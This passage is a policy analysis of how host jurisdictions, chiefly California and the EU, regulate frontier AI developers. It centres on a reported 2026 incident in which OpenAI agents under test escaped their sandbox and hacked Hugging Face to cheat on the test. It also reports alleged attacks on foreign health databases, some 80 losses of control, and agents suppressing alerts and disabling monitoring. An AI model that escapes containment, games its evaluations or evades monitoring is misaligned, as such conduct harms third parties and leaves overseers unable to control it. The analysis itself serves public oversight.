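The United States is itself a host, with most of the leading AI developers and no government above it. It has about 4% of the world's people, so by the share-of-harm model, a rule against accidents whose harm is spread around the world would have to prevent about $24 of damage for every dollar it cost the country, just to break even for the country.

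Its conduct in 2026 roughly fits that incentive. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws by itself. American banks and power companies were obvious targets for attackers using such a model. According to CSIS, the administration, which had opposed AI regulation, then considered requiring the most capable models to pass a government check before release. But the June order only set up voluntary testing. That month the government also barred non-U.S. citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The ban may have protected Americans from foreign hackers, but it did not protect foreigners from Americans who misused the same models.

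Foreign governments can set conditions for companies that sell to their residents, though they can't overrule Washington. The EU has done the most with this power. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, and extra safety duties normally begin at 10^25 computing operations used in training, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Officials can also extend these duties to smaller models they consider dangerous. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights, than any U.S. state law.

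The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

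The Commission enforces this part of the AI Act itself instead of leaving it to the country where a company has its European head office. Ireland therefore cannot delay a case against OpenAI the way it could under the GDPR.

### The limits of a foreign market

A market's power over a company depends on how much the company earns there. A developer that makes $2 billion a year in profit from European customers should accept rules that cost it up to that much each year and leave if they cost more. Its departure would also hurt European hospitals and businesses that use its models, so the EU has reason not to push it that far. The June order on Mythos and Fable added another risk, because it showed that Washington could cut off foreigners' access to American models on its own.

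The United States can also defend its companies by threatening tariffs. In August 2025 President Trump threatened them against countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American technology firms. Three months later the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit. The Commission had its own reasons for the delay, including complaints from European businesses and unfinished technical standards, so it might have proposed it without the threat.

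Europe also sometimes behaves like a host. In late 2023, when the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the most general models with codes of conduct. France wanted to protect Mistral, a young AI company in Paris. They failed, partly because the European Parliament and other member states wanted binding rules. The EU was again harder for one company to win over than a single government, because it has many member states and most of them host no leading developer.

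The EU is weakest at regulating models that a developer never offers for sale. The AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market, and laboratories in San Francisco are outside the territory that European officials can inspect. If a developer used its most capable model only internally, those officials could threaten action against its other products, but they would first have to learn that something had gone wrong. An engineer who wanted to tell them would depend largely on American law for protection.

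## California and OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face. Foreign regulators have little power over a developer's tests, but California could investigate them. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, already knew the company well, because OpenAI began as a charity and he had spent more than a year examining its plan to become more like an ordinary business. His dealings with OpenAI are the fullest test so far of whether a host will act against one of its own leading AI developers.

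### The review of the restructuring

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It later set up a commercial arm under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed to separate the two. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder that supported health care, education and science.

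Opponents said charity law did not allow this. *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, addressed to Bonta, argues that a charity operating in California holds all its assets in trust for its charitable purpose, and that the attorney general must make sure it uses them for that purpose. A coalition of California nonprofits wanted OpenAI to hand its assets to an independent charity. Their precedent was Blue Cross of California, which moved assets into a for-profit company in the 1990s and then gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

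Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her own review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she legally represents the people a charity is meant to serve, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The law therefore required a state official to act for foreigners, although a host normally has little reason to count harm to them. This duty existed only because OpenAI had begun as a charity, so it would not apply to Google or Meta.

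In May 2025, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI that October, and Jennings announced similar terms the next day. The table shows the main terms of the memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) published.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
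| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Covers only safety and security issues |
| Safety committee | It belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | An unpublished 2024 document sets out some of its powers |
| Meetings | Senior executives are available to meet the attorney general every quarter | The agreement does not list what they must disclose |
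| Notice | 21 days' warning before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker nonprofit rights or a headquarters outside California | No explicit veto for the state |
| Headquarters | Both the nonprofit and the company keep their headquarters in California | Subject to the mission and to directors' duties under Delaware law |

The attorney general can also hire experts at OpenAI's expense to review the changes that require notice. This is useful because California has few AI specialists of its own, but it does not fund examinations of new models.

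### The promise to stay in California

Delaware's published list of commitments is much like California's, but it omits the location of OpenAI's headquarters. Delaware would lose little if the company moved from San Francisco to Austin.

California had a good legal reason to want OpenAI's promise to stay, because its courts can hear any kind of claim against a company headquartered in the state. If OpenAI left, a later attorney general might find it harder to enforce the agreement's other terms. But OpenAI also consented to have a San Francisco court settle any dispute about the agreement, which partly solves this problem without the promise.

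The agreement gives mostly economic reasons for OpenAI's commitment to stay in California. Its opening clauses mention thousands of jobs, more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy, and OpenAI's plans to hire more people and generate more tax revenue. None of these clauses connects the headquarters with supervising the company. The first term adds that OpenAI can expand in California "as a result of this agreement", which makes the expansion sound like part of a bargain. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the commitment among the concessions he won, alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets.

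The promise is both a public safeguard and an economic favor to the state. As written, it probably protects the state's legal powers better than its budget, because OpenAI did not commit to keeping any number of employees in California. It could keep its headquarters in San Francisco but move most of its researchers to Seattle, and California would lose most of the income tax they pay.

The press had reported a month earlier that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether Bonta gave up anything in return for the company's promise to stay. But AI developers now know that California's attorney general counts staying in the state as a concession, so hinting at leaving gives them more leverage in the next negotiation.

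### What critics said about the agreement

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee, called the result a "substantial improvement" on the original plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. Its main objection was that the nonprofit and the company had the same directors, with one exception. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors means little if its own directors would have to dismiss themselves. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". The agreement required that, within a year, a second director sit on only one of the boards.

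Shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. A director who delayed a profitable model for safety reasons might therefore lose their seat.

The nonprofit, whose committee can halt a release, also has a financial reason to favor speed. It received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and will get more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That would take average growth of about 17% a year.

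Not For Private Gain also criticized the mission-only rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, which might still leave OpenAI free to oppose a safety law for commercial reasons. It argued that part-time directors probably could not oversee a company with thousands of employees unless the safety committee had its own staff.

Jennings was more confident. She told Delaware Public Media that she would sue if she had to, "and so will the California AG" (*Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*). Bonta sued about a year later, over an incident the agreement had not prevented. The safety committee's duties covered the development of models as well as their release, so they included OpenAI's testing. But the models escaped while OpenAI was still testing them, so the committee's best-known power, to halt a release, was no use.

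### The break-in and the gap in SB 53

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026. Its agents had been taking a cybersecurity test in a supposedly isolated environment. Boone reports that they reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. They were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

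Constantin, citing Politico, also reports that the break-in did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty. This fits the law's definition, which counts a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face. Only the clause on models that deceive their developers leaves some room to argue that the break-in was reportable. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarizes the duty as covering "injuries or damages", which makes it sound much broader than it is.

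SB 53 in most cases requires a report only after serious harm has occurred. By contrast, American aviation rules require operators to report an in-flight fire or a flight control failure even if everyone lands safely, so that investigators can learn from it before anyone dies.

SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would probably have covered the break-in. It would have required a report when an incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt, for example because a model had acted on its own in a way no user requested. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, now calls the outcome a mistake. Just after Newsom signed SB 53, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology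 industry lobbying had weakened it. New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions as SB 53, so it probably has the same gap.

A broader duty would have made little difference to what people learned about the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI announced it anyway. It would have mattered more for the incidents OpenAI did not announce.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, although it had lobbied against the law the year before. The change would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

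This would be a real improvement, but it would leave two gaps. First, a company could detect an escape and still not have to report it unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident. Second, the monitoring would cover only attacks on other organizations. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones, and such an attack could be an early warning of a worse one.

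OpenAI made the request ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing most of that year's bills, so legislators had very little time to act. If they do not take it up in 2027, they will find it hard to blame their inaction on fear that OpenAI would leave. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Other developers could still object, and smaller companies may find such costs harder to bear.

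### The subpoenas and the lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena on September 30. On November 16, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, he sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it had them under control. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI removed protections from models during experiments and broke its own internal policies. In the weeks before the attack, it also allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. Bonta says OpenAI's agents carried out similar attacks on other targets, including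 foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

Xinhua reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted at least 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only about a third of them. The total does not measure their severity, because an agent opening a forbidden web page and an agent attacking a hospital could each count as one incident.

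Bonta says OpenAI refused to give him detailed information about all of the incidents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is true, California had the right to demand evidence because it hosts OpenAI, but it could not get that evidence quickly. The lawsuit may help, because each side in a civil case can normally demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath.

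OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed escapes, so it is fair to ask why the complaint names only OpenAI. Bonta could answer that a state has to start with one company and that the Hugging Face attack was unusually serious, but this would be more convincing if he also investigated Anthropic and Meta.

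### Why the state used older laws

The complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute in its title, and does not mention SB 53 or the 2025 agreement in its introduction. The table compares what Bonta could do under each.

| Legal basis | In the complaint's title? | What Bonta might have to prove | What he could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | Yes | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | Court orders, restitution and up to $2,500 per violation |
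| Public nuisance | Yes | Interference with a right that the public shares | An order to remove the danger |
| SB 53 | No | That OpenAI did not follow its published safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| 2025 agreement | No | That directors considered profits in a safety decision | The agreement sets no penalty |

SB 53 could still matter in the case because the Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful business practices, so the state can use it against a company that has broken another statute. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety practices, which gives the state more statements to compare with their conduct. Without that duty, a cautious company could protect itself from such lawsuits by promising less.

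Bonta's allegation that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety resembles what the 2025 agreement forbids. But the agreement governs how directors make safety decisions, so he would probably need records of their meetings to prove a breach. He could still sue after signing it because he reserved all his rights. His agreement not to object to the restructuring also depended on OpenAI having told him all the material facts. If the case shows that the company misled him about safety in 2025, he might have grounds to reopen the restructuring.

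The size of any penalty will depend heavily on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. If the judge instead counted one misleading statement to each of a million customers, the maximum would be $5 billion. Bonta is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations.

The nuisance claim is harder to predict. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, and they settled in 2019 for $305 million. But in 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected nuisance claims against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI could argue that it has fixed its testing environment, so there is no danger left to remove. Boone reports that Bonta points to the company's disclosure in October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable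 monitoring.

### How California did on the four tests

California has done well on the first test, acting against its largest firms. OpenAI is one of the most valuable companies in the state, and Bonta has asked for orders that could change how it develops models. The suit was less daring than it would have been a few years earlier, because AI had become a major concern for voters and at least eight other states had already sued OpenAI. But those cases were about ChatGPT's effects on its users, while California's is about what happened inside the company during testing. A state where OpenAI only sells its products would have had more trouble investigating that.

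The evidence on whether the exit threat influenced California is mixed. After the reports that OpenAI might leave, the state still obtained limits on how OpenAI makes safety decisions, but it also allowed the restructuring the company wanted. By the time Bonta sued in 2026, OpenAI had promised to stay, and it seems to have made no new threat to leave before the suit.

California has not yet faced the downturn test. The state was forecasting deficits when Bonta sued, but its income from the AI boom had not collapsed. The case could easily last long enough for that to happen. California's lawsuit against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh took about six years from the complaint to the appeal ruling.

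The strongest evidence concerns victims outside California. Hugging Face is based in New York, and some of the other alleged targets belonged to foreign governments. An order to contain the agents properly would protect them as much as it would protect Californians. The state also has some financial interest in the case, as New York did with Standard Chartered, because any civil penalties would go to public funds in California and not to Hugging Face.

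### What each outcome would show

People couldn't judge California's firmness from a settlement until they had read its terms, since strict officials settle cases too. The strongest evidence of firmness would be terms requiring a full public account of the 80 or so incidents and regular inspections by experts whom OpenAI did not choose. Money alone would be weaker evidence, since a payment of $300 million would be about 1.5% of a year's revenue at $20 billion. If OpenAI also promised new offices or jobs in California, people outside the state would have good reason to suspect that it had given up some of their protection in return.

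If a judge dismissed the case because the older laws did not apply, the fault would lie in the law, not in Bonta's will to enforce it. California's credibility would then depend on whether the legislature closed the gap in SB 53. The legislature has the power to do so, and the leading developer in the case has already asked it to close part of the gap. If Bonta or a successor dropped the case after OpenAI hinted that it might leave the state, that would be some of the clearest evidence yet that California cannot regulate the company credibly.

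A judgment for OpenAI after a full trial might show that the allegations were wrong or that the state could not prove them, but it would not show that California was afraid to pursue the case. A judgment for the state would establish that courts in a host jurisdiction can control how a developer tests unreleased models, something Florida or Brussels could not easily do. California would then have to enforce the order, perhaps while the order was delaying OpenAI's next model and the state needed the tax revenue.
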